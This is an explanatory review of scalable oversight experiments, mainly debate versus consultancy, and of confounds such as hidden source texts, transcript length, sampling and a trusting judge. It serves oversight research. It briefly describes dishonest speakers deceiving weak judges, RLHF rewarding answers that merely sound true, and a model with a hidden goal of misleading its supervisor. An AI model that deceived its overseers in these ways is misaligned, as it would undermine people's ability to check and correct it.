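# Judge access, model strength and token budgets as confounds in scalable oversight experiments

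## What do scalable oversight experiments compare?

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks where they know more, or reason better, than the supervisor. The usual way of steering a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more common. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety. If raters can't distinguish true answers from ones that merely sound true, their ratings will train the model to give answers that sound true, whether or not they are.

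Researchers have proposed several protocols for getting around this. A protocol fixes who speaks, in what order, what each party sees and who decides. Protocols are hard to test because oversight matters most on tasks where nobody can say whether the supervisor got it right. As Michael (2024) observes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers want to measure improvement where they don't know what improvement would look like. They therefore use questions with known answers and withhold those answers from the procedure. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used competition-style mathematics problems for this reason. It used the known answers to score its oversight methods and trained on them in only one reference run. Anyone who had such answers for a real oversight problem would train on them directly instead of using a weak judge.

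### Sandwiching

Much of this work builds on a design that Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. They then look for a way for the less capable group, helped by the model, to match the judgments of the more capable one. In one of Cotra's examples, people fluent in English and French first train a translation model with their feedback, and researchers then try to get equally good training from people who barely know one of the two languages. In another, people who can't code supervise a model that writes short programs.

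*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turns this into an experiment. The non-experts may use any technique they like, but they can't get help from the experts, including through written materials. They continue until they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts then check whether they were right, and the cycle repeats with a better technique. The aim is to find a technique that works on the first attempt, because no expert could do this check for a model that outperforms all of them.

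*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* simplifies its own trial in two ways. Participants could only chat with a fixed model, not retrain it, and the answer keys of existing datasets stood in for the experts. One dataset, MMLU, contains exam questions up to professional level. The other, QuALITY, asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to deal with.

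| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model outperformed both the model alone and themselves unaided, but still fell well short of the experts. The trial was small, with four participants per task after Bowman and colleagues dropped two who did so well unaided (84% and 89%) that the model no longer outperformed them. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers of a superhuman model would not.

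### Four procedures on one question

Free conversation with one model is one possible protocol. The question "Is 2,021 a prime number?" can show how the main alternatives differ. The correct answer is no, because 2,021 = 43 × 47. Finding those factors takes some work, but checking them takes one multiplication. Oversight protocols try to exploit this kind of difference in effort.

In direct question answering, the judge (the human or weaker model that decides) answers alone. Asked whether 2,021 is prime, a hurried judge might try 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, find that none divides it, and say yes. This method is a baseline rather than an oversight protocol, and shows what the judge could do without help from the stronger model.

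Consultancy adds one stronger speaker, who argues for one answer without an opponent. The judge can usually ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a baseline to find out what an adversary contributes. Their consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. If the question were whether 2,021 is prime, a consultant defending "no" would show the judge 43 × 47, while one defending "yes" would list all the small primes that don't divide 2,021 and leave out 43. These roles are called assigned because the experimenter picks the answer; in open roles the speaker picks it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the everyday situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Open roles are closer to that situation, since an ordinary chatbot doesn't have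 to argue for a falsehood half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this forced advocacy probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

Debate puts two speakers against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) originally proposed that two agents take turns making short statements, after which a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. If the question is whether 2021 is prime, the "yes" speaker can list small primes that don't divide it, but the "no" speaker can reply with 43 × 47, which the judge can multiply to check. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that training speakers to win would also train them to be truthful. For open-ended tasks, which have no fixed pair of answers to assign, some experimenters use a proposer, which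 writes a solution, and a critic, which assesses it for the judge.

Weak-to-strong training involves no conversation. Burns and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. They train a small model on correct labels and let it label new examples. In the number case, it would call 2,021 prime, along with many other numbers that have no small factor.
2. They train a strong model on those flawed labels.
3. They train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

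The strong model in step 2 might copy its teacher's mistakes. But it might already have an accurate concept of a prime, use the imperfect labels to identify that concept as the relevant one, and get 2,021 right even though its teacher got it wrong. When a strong model performs better than the weaker model whose labels it trained on, this is called weak-to-strong generalization.

### Judge accuracy and the performance gap recovered

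For the protocols with a judge, the main measure is judge accuracy: the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define it for debates between two copies of the same model. For consultancy they run every question twice, with the consultant defending a different answer each time, and take the mean:

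consultancy accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the correct answer + accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one)

A judge who always believes the consultant scores 100% on the half of the questions where the consultant argues for the correct answer and 0% on the other half. This averages to 50%, the same as guessing.

Khan and colleagues used stories from QuALITY that the speakers could read and the judge could not. Language-model judges scored 48% with no help, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. A judge who could read the story scored 92.5%. The 48% and 92.5% are reference scores needed to interpret the other two. For example, 76% with debate would be a poor result if the unaided judge scored 75%.

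Performance gap recovered (PGR) puts a method's score and its two references into one number:

PGR = (method − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

Burns and colleagues devised performance gap recovered (PGR) for weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model scored no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means that it matched a strong model trained on correct labels. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the PGR was typically about one half. The same formula also works for judges. On Khan and colleagues' figures, debate closes about 62% of the gap between the unaided judge and the judge with the story, and consultancy closes about 13%.

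PGR depends heavily on the choice of references, though. In the 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues compared a model trained against a judge alone with a model trained in debate before the same judge. The two peaked at 72.6% and 74.7% accuracy, and a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate's gain of about two percentage points is therefore a PGR of 45%. The lower reference here is already a trained strong model. Burns and colleagues use something closer to the weak judge's own score on the problems, which was 66.7%. With that as the lower reference, the same debate result would give a PGR of 76%, and the model trained without debate would get 56%. So PGRs from different studies aren't comparable unless the references match. A high PGR also doesn't show whether the strong model learned the task from its supervision or already knew it.

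### What changes when a second speaker joins

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where humans played every role, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. It is tempting to credit the ten points to the clash between the debaters. But there may be confounds, a confound being anything other than the protocol that differs between two compared conditions and could explain the result. Replacing one consultant with two debaters changes at least four things at once:

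- **Both answers get a defence.** With a consultant, the judge hears the case for the correct answer only half the time. With debaters, the judge always hears it.
- **The judge reads about twice as much,** if every speaker has the same allowance. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study asked all speakers to stay within 150 words a turn. Over three rounds this comes to about 450 words from a consultant and 900 from a pair of debaters.
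- **The strong model produces more samples.** Two speakers mean at least two draws per round. In that same study each debater also wrote four versions of every turn and kept the most persuasive (best-of-N, with N = 4), a step the paper describes only for debaters. This makes 24 candidate speeches per debate, against three for a consultancy without the selection step.
- **Each speaker can reply to the other.** A false claim may now meet a rebuttal.

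Only the last of these differences is the adversarial exchange. The conditions can differ in other ways too, some of which favour the baseline. In the 2024 study, for example, the judge could question the consultant but not the debaters.

Some confounds are easy to remove. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's limits on text and quotations, so that each round had the same maximum length in both conditions. The judge chose when to stop, and debates were 68% of the length of consultancies, so extra reading can't account for the ten-point difference. Khan and colleagues gave consultants 300 words per argument and debaters 150, which caps either transcript at 900 words. They also wanted a cap because language-model judges tend to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues checked their 2024 setup by cutting best-of-4 to a single sample and three rounds to one. Neither change had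 much effect on judge accuracy.

Even when a consultancy is as long as a debate, it defends only one answer. A consultant who writes 900 words for the wrong answer still makes no case for the correct one. Double consultancy fixes this by showing the judge two independently written cases, one for each answer. If length and sampling also match, a debate differs from a double consultancy only in that the speakers can respond to each other.

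### The procedure and the exchange

Papers often conflate two claims that need different evidence. The first is that judges do better with a procedure than with some alternative. The second is that the adversarial exchange causes the improvement, so judges would lose it if the speakers stopped answering each other. Comparing debate with direct question answering can support the first claim but not the second, because the two procedures differ in too many other ways.

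In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues had two agents compete to choose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a classifier that saw only a few. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. A single helpful agent picking informative pixels might have done as well as the competing agents, so a 2026 reworking of the experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, adds consultancy and gives every protocol the same selection budget.

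Which claim is true matters a lot for the long-run case for debate, though it may not matter to someone who just wants better labels today. The argument that debate will keep working as models grow more capable depends on an equally capable opponent exposing each lie. If the benefit came from a longer transcript or an extra sample instead, that argument would give no reason to expect the benefit to last against a very persuasive liar.

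A debate procedure can also improve judges' verdicts even when the exchange between speakers adds little. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weak judges assess stronger models' solutions to programming and logic puzzles. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and the consultant defended its own solution, so nobody had to argue for a position they hadn't chosen. Debate beat consultancy on three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They then removed the rebuttals, leaving the judge with the solution and the critic's opening statement. On those three pairings, the judges gave the same verdict as before in 94–99% of cases, with no measurable loss of quality. A single independent critique had therefore provided nearly all the benefit,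 with less computation. The study covered only five pairings and measured only verdicts on finished answers, so rebuttals may still help when the verdicts are used to train the speakers.

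## How much of debate's advantage comes from hiding the text from the judge?

Most of the early evidence that debate helps judges comes from hidden-text tasks, where the speakers answer a question about a text and the judge sees only the parts they quote. The design is popular because it can make any judge a non-expert, even a language model as capable as the debaters. But it also creates a confound, because a judge who hasn't read the text will do better with almost any honest information about it. If accuracy rises after a debate, the judge may have weighed the arguments well or may simply have seen the relevant passage.

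### How a hidden-text debate works

Debate experiments that hide the text from the judge usually draw on QuALITY, a dataset of questions about short stories. The question writers read a whole story and wrote questions with four possible answers. Other people then tried to answer them, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the story. Debate researchers mostly use the hard questions, which all the unhurried readers got right and most of the hurried ones got wrong. They keep the correct answer and one wrong answer, usually the one readers considered the best distractor.

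Michael and colleagues ran their debates as follows:

1. The two debaters read the story, which was about 28,000 characters long on average. The judge saw only the question and the two answers, and said how likely each answer seemed.
2. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each had 750 characters and could use up to 250 of them for quotations from the story.
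3. The judge read both statements. Yellow highlighting marked the passages that came word for word from the story.
4. The judge commented or asked questions, gave new probabilities, and either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty for another round. From then on the debaters took turns.

Together, the debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge was little help to the judges. In 91% of the debates, the judges started with estimates between 45% and 55%, so they were close to guessing.

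Khan and colleagues automated the quotation check for debates between language models. A debater puts each quotation between tags, and a program searches the story for the same string of words, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The program labels the quotation "verified" if it finds a match and "unverified" if it doesn't, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. A match shows only that the words occur in the story, so the judge has to rely on the other debater to point out if they are taken out of context or contradicted later in the story.

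### From null results to positive ones

The first two trials on QuALITY found no benefit from debate. In both, judges could look at the story, but only for a limited time.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one, using up to 500 characters and one to three short extracts from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to judge each question. They saw the story alone, the story with both sides' extracts, or the story with the extracts and the arguments. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had considered it the best distractor. Accuracy on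 these was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so judges may have needed rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having new writers attack the existing arguments. The judges were the 16 most accurate of 32 people in a pilot, and had up to five minutes per judgment with the story open. They chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, 72.8% when they also had the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences weren't statistically significant. Judges could also abstain, and a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure made them more cautious in every condition,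 but the arguments still showed no benefit.

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge entirely. They also recruited stronger debaters, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team among their 19 participants. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. This ten-point advantage, based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies, just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that accuracy on these questions could reach at most about 92.5%, because some of the answers marked correct were arguable or wrong. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, the advantage disappeared, with 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human speakers did, and often repeated earlier quotations.

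The change from null to positive results cannot be attributed entirely to the hidden text. Michael and colleagues also used different debaters, allowed more rounds and let the judge ask questions. They used a different baseline too, comparing two speakers with one, whereas Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus extracts with extracts alone. An experiment could easily find a large difference on the first comparison and none on the second.

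Khan and colleagues then got a positive result with language models as debaters. Their main debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. The judges were language models and 21 people. The two reference scores come from a "naive" judge, who sees only the question and the answers, and an "expert" judge, who can also read the full story.

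| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only ("naive") | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story ("expert") | 92.5% | 89% (published figure) |

In the human column, the naive judges answered a separate set of 24 questions, while the debates and consultancies used 47 others, because people can't judge the same question twice without remembering it. Some of the 28-point difference between 60% and 88% may therefore come from the different questions. The 89% comes from the creators of QuALITY and is probably too low for these questions, since Khan and colleagues kept only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly.

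### What a quotation does for a judge who hasn't read the story

One question in the two-turn study is about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is to deliver its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. In one extract, the ship tells its passengers, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." A judge who sees that line hardly needs an argument. The debater for the correct answer also points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, but anyone with the full text could check it with a word search.

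A debate about such a story could raise the judge's accuracy in two ways. The speakers might retrieve evidence by finding the line that settles the question, or they might improve verification by exposing a flaw in the other side's reasoning that the judge would have missed. Debate's promise for scalable oversight depends mostly on verification, because an overseer of a very capable model will often have all the relevant material and still be unable to tell whether the model's conclusion follows from it.

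Showing judges the quotations without the arguments is a simple way to separate their effects. Khan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In both debate and consultancy, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, higher with arguments and quotations, and highest with quotations alone. They suggest that free text gives a speaker with the wrong answer more room to persuade. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because this is more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models. Kenton and colleagues later concluded from this result that the verified quotations, not the arguments, account for most of the judge's accuracy on QuALITY. In the two trials by Parrish and colleagues, judges also did at least as well with extracts alone, which fits this interpretation.

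Judges' mistakes in the hidden-text studies were also largely failures of retrieval. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. The most common cause in debates was that the debater with the correct answer had picked poor quotations, which happened in 67% of the errors. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant with the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of their consultancy errors. Of the 16 judges who filled in Khan and colleagues' questionnaire, 81% reported relying mostly on the quotations.

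The amount of quoted text doesn't explain debate's advantage. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters combined. Over a whole session, consultancies revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debates only 3.5%, yet the judges of debates were more accurate. Which passages the judge sees seems to matter more. A dishonest consultant can leave out the damaging passage, while an opponent has a strong incentive to look for it. Debate is therefore useful even if judges ignore most of the rhetoric, because two motivated readers search the text for opposing evidence. This is evidence that debate is a good way to search a document, but much weaker evidence that it helps a judge follow reasoning that would otherwise be too hard.

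### The judge alone, with and without the text

Comparing Khan and colleagues' naive and expert judges also shows how much of the judge's difficulty comes from the experimenter's decision to hide the text.

The condition without the text tested whether the judge already knew the answers, since the stories are in the public domain and a language model could have memorized them in training. The judge scored 48%, about the same as guessing, which suggests that memorization wasn't a serious problem. But it also means that the judge started with nothing to go on, so there was a lot of room for any help to show up as a gain. With the text and no speakers, the same judge scored 92.5%, so it could already do the reasoning and needed help only because it couldn't see the story.

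In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues ran both conditions on a larger scale. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to language models. In six of the tasks, judge and speakers saw the same material. The remaining three, which they call extractive, came with an article that only the speakers could read:

- QuALITY, with the selection of questions that Khan and colleagues had used for model judges.
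- BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. Language models may know many of these answers already, so hiding the article takes less away from them.
- A version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation of the correct answer as the article. A judge who gets this article has something close to an answer key.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (about equal), and Gemini Pro 1.5. Across the extractive tasks, judges without the article did better with a debate than alone, except for Gemma 7B, which did no better. So the main result on QuALITY held with other models and texts. But every judge did best when it got the article and answered alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is better to give even a weak model the information directly than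 to filter it through an oversight protocol.

In one sense, losing to a judge who has the article doesn't count much against debate. If a superhuman model knows something that its overseers don't, nobody can hand them an article that contains it. The judge with the article is an upper bound, and a method that gets part of the way there could still be valuable.

However, the comparison limits what the positive result can show, because on the extractive tasks debate made up for only part of the loss from hiding the text, and judges never did better with debate than with the text itself. Most of the advantage disappears when nothing is hidden. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research agenda, reports that in the 2024 results debate didn't significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly when there was no information gap.

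### Letting the judge check a few facts

Real overseers will often be somewhere between these two conditions. They might be able to check a few claims but not all of them. A later experiment with Llama models found that an extra check doesn't always help the judge.

The experimenter had a language model invent three fictional continents, with about a page of politics and history for each, then generated 106 questions about them. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter model debated each question for three rounds, and both could read the page. The judge, which was either the same model or one with 8 billion parameters, couldn't see the page. It could submit a fixed number of factual statements from the debate to an oracle, another copy of the large model, which checked each statement against the page and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater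 won.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The large judge was fooled more than four times as often with one or two queries as with none. To find out why, the experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without queries but wrong with them.

About 60% of the large judge's new errors came from bad answers by the oracle. The judge would pick a statement by the honest debater that was true, or close enough, and the oracle would reject it. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention any dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". Instead it answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

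About 80% of the small judge's new errors came from a different mistake. It would check a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, get a "yes", and conclude that this debater had the better case. A more careful oracle would prevent many of the large judge's errors but not these. A judge with only one or two queries has to know which claims matter, and that is hard to know without having read the text.

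The experiment is small. Most of the figures come from 318 debates, but the one for 20 queries comes from only 39. The dishonest debater won none of those 39, but that would happen about one time in seven even if its true chance of winning each debate were 5%, so the result is weak evidence that more queries solve the problem. The large judge was also right in 98% of debates before it could check anything, which left almost no room for improvement. The experiment had no naive judge that saw only the question and the answers, so some of that 98% could come from wording that made the true answers sound more plausible.

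Still, a judge might repeat the small judge's mistake with verified quotations. A quotation that passes the string match can be true but irrelevant or misleading, and the judge might give it too much weight because of its label. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that quotations help the honest side more than the dishonest one overall. One likely reason is that debaters who have read the whole text choose the quotations, whereas in the oracle experiment a judge who had read none of it chose what to check.

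### Is a hidden text a fair stand-in for expertise?

The main defence of hiding the text is practical. As Michael explains, it's hard to design repeatable tests in which non-experts supervise experts, and reading comprehension is a common substitute. A proper test in medicine or physics would need experts for every question, plus non-experts who haven't picked up the answers from earlier rounds. With a short story, the only difference between an expert and a non-expert is having read it. The answers are already available, and the experimenter can repeat the test with a model judge as often as they like.

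Khan and colleagues add reasons, specific to language models, for hiding a long story from the judge. A judge that can answer from its own knowledge may ignore the debate, while a judge without the story has to use it. Hiding the text also lets the best available model be the judge, which mattered in 2024 because weaker models were poor at following arguments. Finally, a long story has plausible quotations for either answer, whereas on exam questions or mathematics problems, models that had to defend a wrong answer often conceded, which made the judge's job too easy.

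Information gaps are arguably also part of the real oversight problem. An overseer may need an answer that depends on thousands of scientific papers they have no time to read. Michael and colleagues' judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing 3.5% of the story, which is encouraging for such cases. But nobody has shown that the same approach works on that much evidence, and Khan and colleagues list this as an open question.

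The usual reply is that future models will differ from their overseers in more than what they have read. Kenton and colleagues expect them to differ in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge too, and argue that experiments should also use gaps of these kinds. Showing the judge the right passage can close an information gap, but a reasoning gap can remain even after the judge has seen everything. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates that their strongest judge got wrong on a logic task where it could see every premise, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own faulty logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge hadn't made use of it.

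Hidden-text debates also depend on evidence that a program can check. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge could not tell. Much of what a very capable model knows may come from its training rather than from a document it could quote.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without giving anyone a private text. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments in front of non-experts or less capable models. The researchers preferred this kind of gap between debaters and judges because it also covers abilities such as persuasion. Human judges improved from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while most of the model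 judges had no comparable gain. So debate can help people even when the experimenter hasn't hidden a document from them, although non-experts in these subjects lack facts as well as reasoning skill. A drawback of this design is that the experimenter can't give a judge a stronger model's general ability, whereas an experimenter who hides a story can later show it to the judge and measure exactly how much its absence mattered.

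## Is consultancy a fair baseline for debate?

When experimenters hide the text, an unaided judge has almost no evidence, so debate easily beats that baseline. Consultancy can also be easy to beat, although it looks tougher because the judge gets some help in both conditions. Experimenters usually assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who tends to believe the consultant will score close to 50%, however much that judge knows.

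### How trusting the consultant lowers the score

Suppose that a judge answers 65% of questions correctly alone. With a consultant, the same judge accepts the consultant's answer 80% of the time without really checking it, and decides independently the other 20% of the time. Since the consultant is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 53%

The consultant has lowered the judge's accuracy by 12 points, from 65% to 53%. If the judge then scored 65% with debate, a researcher could report that debate beats consultancy by 12 points, even though the judge does just as well with no help. The 53% reflects the judge's trust in a consultant whose side the experimenter chose by coin toss, not anything about debate. The same trust lowers accuracy much less in a debate, because the judge can't believe both speakers.

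The score depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. If the consultant defended the correct answer 90% of the time, the same judge, behaving the same way, would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 85%.

Some experimenters report how often the judge agreed with the consultant, and this rate limits how accurate the judge can be. Suppose the consultant argues for the correct answer in 50 of 100 consultancies and for a wrong one in the other 50, and the judge agrees with the consultant in 90. The judge's accuracy is then at most 60%, which requires that all ten disagreements be with consultants who were wrong, since the judge gets those ten right plus the 50 in which the consultant was right.

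In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report that the GPT-4-Turbo judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. That judge's consultancy score of 54% is therefore unsurprising. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained their own GPT-4-Turbo judge, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultants had not yet been trained to persuade. That agreement rate caps its accuracy at 78%.

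The human judges in Khan et al. were harder to persuade than the model judge. They were 78% accurate with consultancy, so they agreed with the consultants at most 72% of the time. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges and by 22 points with the model judge, and the model's deference to consultants probably explains much of the difference.

Consultancy can also be worse than giving the judge no help. Kenton and colleagues included college-level questions with images that both the judge and the speakers could see. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, consultancy gave significantly worse results on these questions, while debate made no significant difference. If they had compared debate only with consultancy, they would have reported a clear win for debate on that task.

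Consultancy is easily mistaken for a neutral control. Quanta Magazine contrasted the 76% that model judges scored in debates with the 54% they scored in "debate-free tests", which it said was barely better than flipping a coin. The 54% comes from consultancy, so it doesn't measure how well judges do without help.

### A judge trained to be less trusting

Arnesen and colleagues wanted a tougher baseline, so they trained their judge before comparing protocols. The untrained judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with the speaker too often and was overconfident. They needed a calibrated judge, one that is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, because they planned to use the judge's confidence as a training signal for the speakers.

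They fine-tuned the judge on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They used the human judges' verdicts and confidence levels as labels instead of the true answers, so roughly 10% of the labels may have been wrong. In the instructions, they told the judge that half of all consultants defend a wrong answer and asked it to consider whether a consultant with the correct answer would have had better arguments. To measure confidence, they used the probability the judge assigned to each speaker's name, which was better calibrated than the percentage it wrote down.

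On held-out transcripts, the trained judge was more accurate and better calibrated for both debate and consultancy. If anything, it was too suspicious of new speakers. It sided with the first version of the researchers' own consultant only 36% of the time, and with the fully trained version 50% of the time. The researchers suspect this is because the judge had learned from humans and GPT-4-Turbo, while their consultant was a much smaller model. A judge calibrated for one set of speakers may need recalibrating for another.

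### Where debate's nine points came from

The speakers in this experiment were copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, in a version that could read a whole story. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters and consultants separately. They first fine-tuned the model on transcripts of earlier debates or consultancies, then used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). In this method, the model writes two versions of a speech and is trained to favor the one that worked better, as measured by the judge's final confidence. The test used 433 hard questions from QuALITY. The judge could not see the story, and each speaker gave two speeches.

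The researchers then inserted two procedures between ordinary consultancy and debate, so that each one adds something to the one before it:

| Procedure | What the judge gets | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case, for a randomly assigned answer | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% | +4 |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, read together | 75% | +3 |
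| Debate | A case for each answer, read together, with a chance to reply | 77% | +2 |

**Hearing both sides (four points).** Ensembled consultancy runs two single consultancies on the same question, one for each answer, and averages the judge's probabilities. Suppose B is correct. The judge gives A an 80% chance after reading the case for A, and gives B a 90% chance after reading the case for B. In single consultancy, this trusting judge gets one verdict wrong and one right, for an accuracy of 50%. In ensembled consultancy, its probabilities for B, 20% and 90%, average 55%, so it correctly chooses B. Averaging cancels any trust or suspicion that applies equally to both speakers. It also helps when one answer has much stronger evidence than the other.

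**Comparing the cases directly (three points).** Double consultancy presents the two cases side by side, and the judge gives one verdict. It has as many speeches as debate, so it also removes some of the difference in computation.

The last two points could come from either of two differences between debate and double consultancy. Debaters write their second speech after reading the other side's first. They were also trained against an opponent, while the consultants were trained to persuade a judge who heard nobody else.

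Another experiment, with separately trained one-turn speakers, suggests that training matters more. When each speaker gives a single speech, nobody can reply, so a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge. Judges were still as accurate with one-turn debates as with two-turn ones, which suggests that the replies hadn't helped them much. Before DPO, judges were equally accurate with one-turn debaters and double consultants. From about halfway through training, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultant.

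Changes in the speeches support the same conclusion. In the two-turn experiment, the fully trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had before DPO. The consultant quoted less as training went on, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that unsupported claims look worse next to an opponent's evidence, so debaters learn to avoid them.

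With only the usual baseline, the researchers could have attributed nine points to the exchange between debaters. The extra conditions reduce that to at most two, and the one-turn result suggests that even those may not come from rebuttal.

Their breakdown by difficulty complicates this a little. They asked the debate model, before DPO, which answer it would rather defend. It chose the correct one 66% of the time, and they called those questions easy and the rest hard. Debate's total advantage over single consultancy is nine points in both groups, but it is made up differently:

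| Step | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single to ensembled consultancy | +5.7 | +2.6 |
| Ensembled to double consultancy | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Double consultancy to debate | +0.3 | +3.7 |

On easy questions, double consultancy did as well as debate. Nearly all of debate's advantage came on questions where the model playing the speakers would have chosen the wrong answer, which is where oversight matters most. There were only about 150 of these questions, so the pattern may be due to chance, but it's a reason not to dismiss the last two points.

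### Letting the consultant choose a side

All these procedures assign the speakers' answers. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the consultant choose instead. Training would work like this:

1. The consultant picks an answer and writes a justification.
2. The judge estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and should do so as if the consultant's side had been chosen at random.
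3. The consultant gets this estimate as its reward, so it learns to be as convincing as possible.

After training, the supervisor takes the consultant's choice as the answer. Roger argues that a consultant trained to be convincing will choose the truth whenever the truth is easier to argue for. Suppose the best case for the correct answer convinces the judge to 80%, and the best case for the wrong one to 70%. The judge would accept either case, so assigned consultancy gives 50% accuracy. An open consultant trained to maximize the judge's belief would pick the correct answer every time. This would hold even for a model with a hidden goal of misleading its supervisor, as long as training has actually made it maximize its reward.

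Roger also argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate. If the truth is slightly more convincing on average but the judge's reaction to any single argument is very unpredictable, the outcome of a debate is close to random. A consultant that can't predict these reactions does best by always choosing the side that is more convincing on average, which is the truth. An open consultant can also work through a long calculation before picking a side, whereas an assigned speaker has little reason to start one because the result might support the other answer. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with reinforcement learning, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

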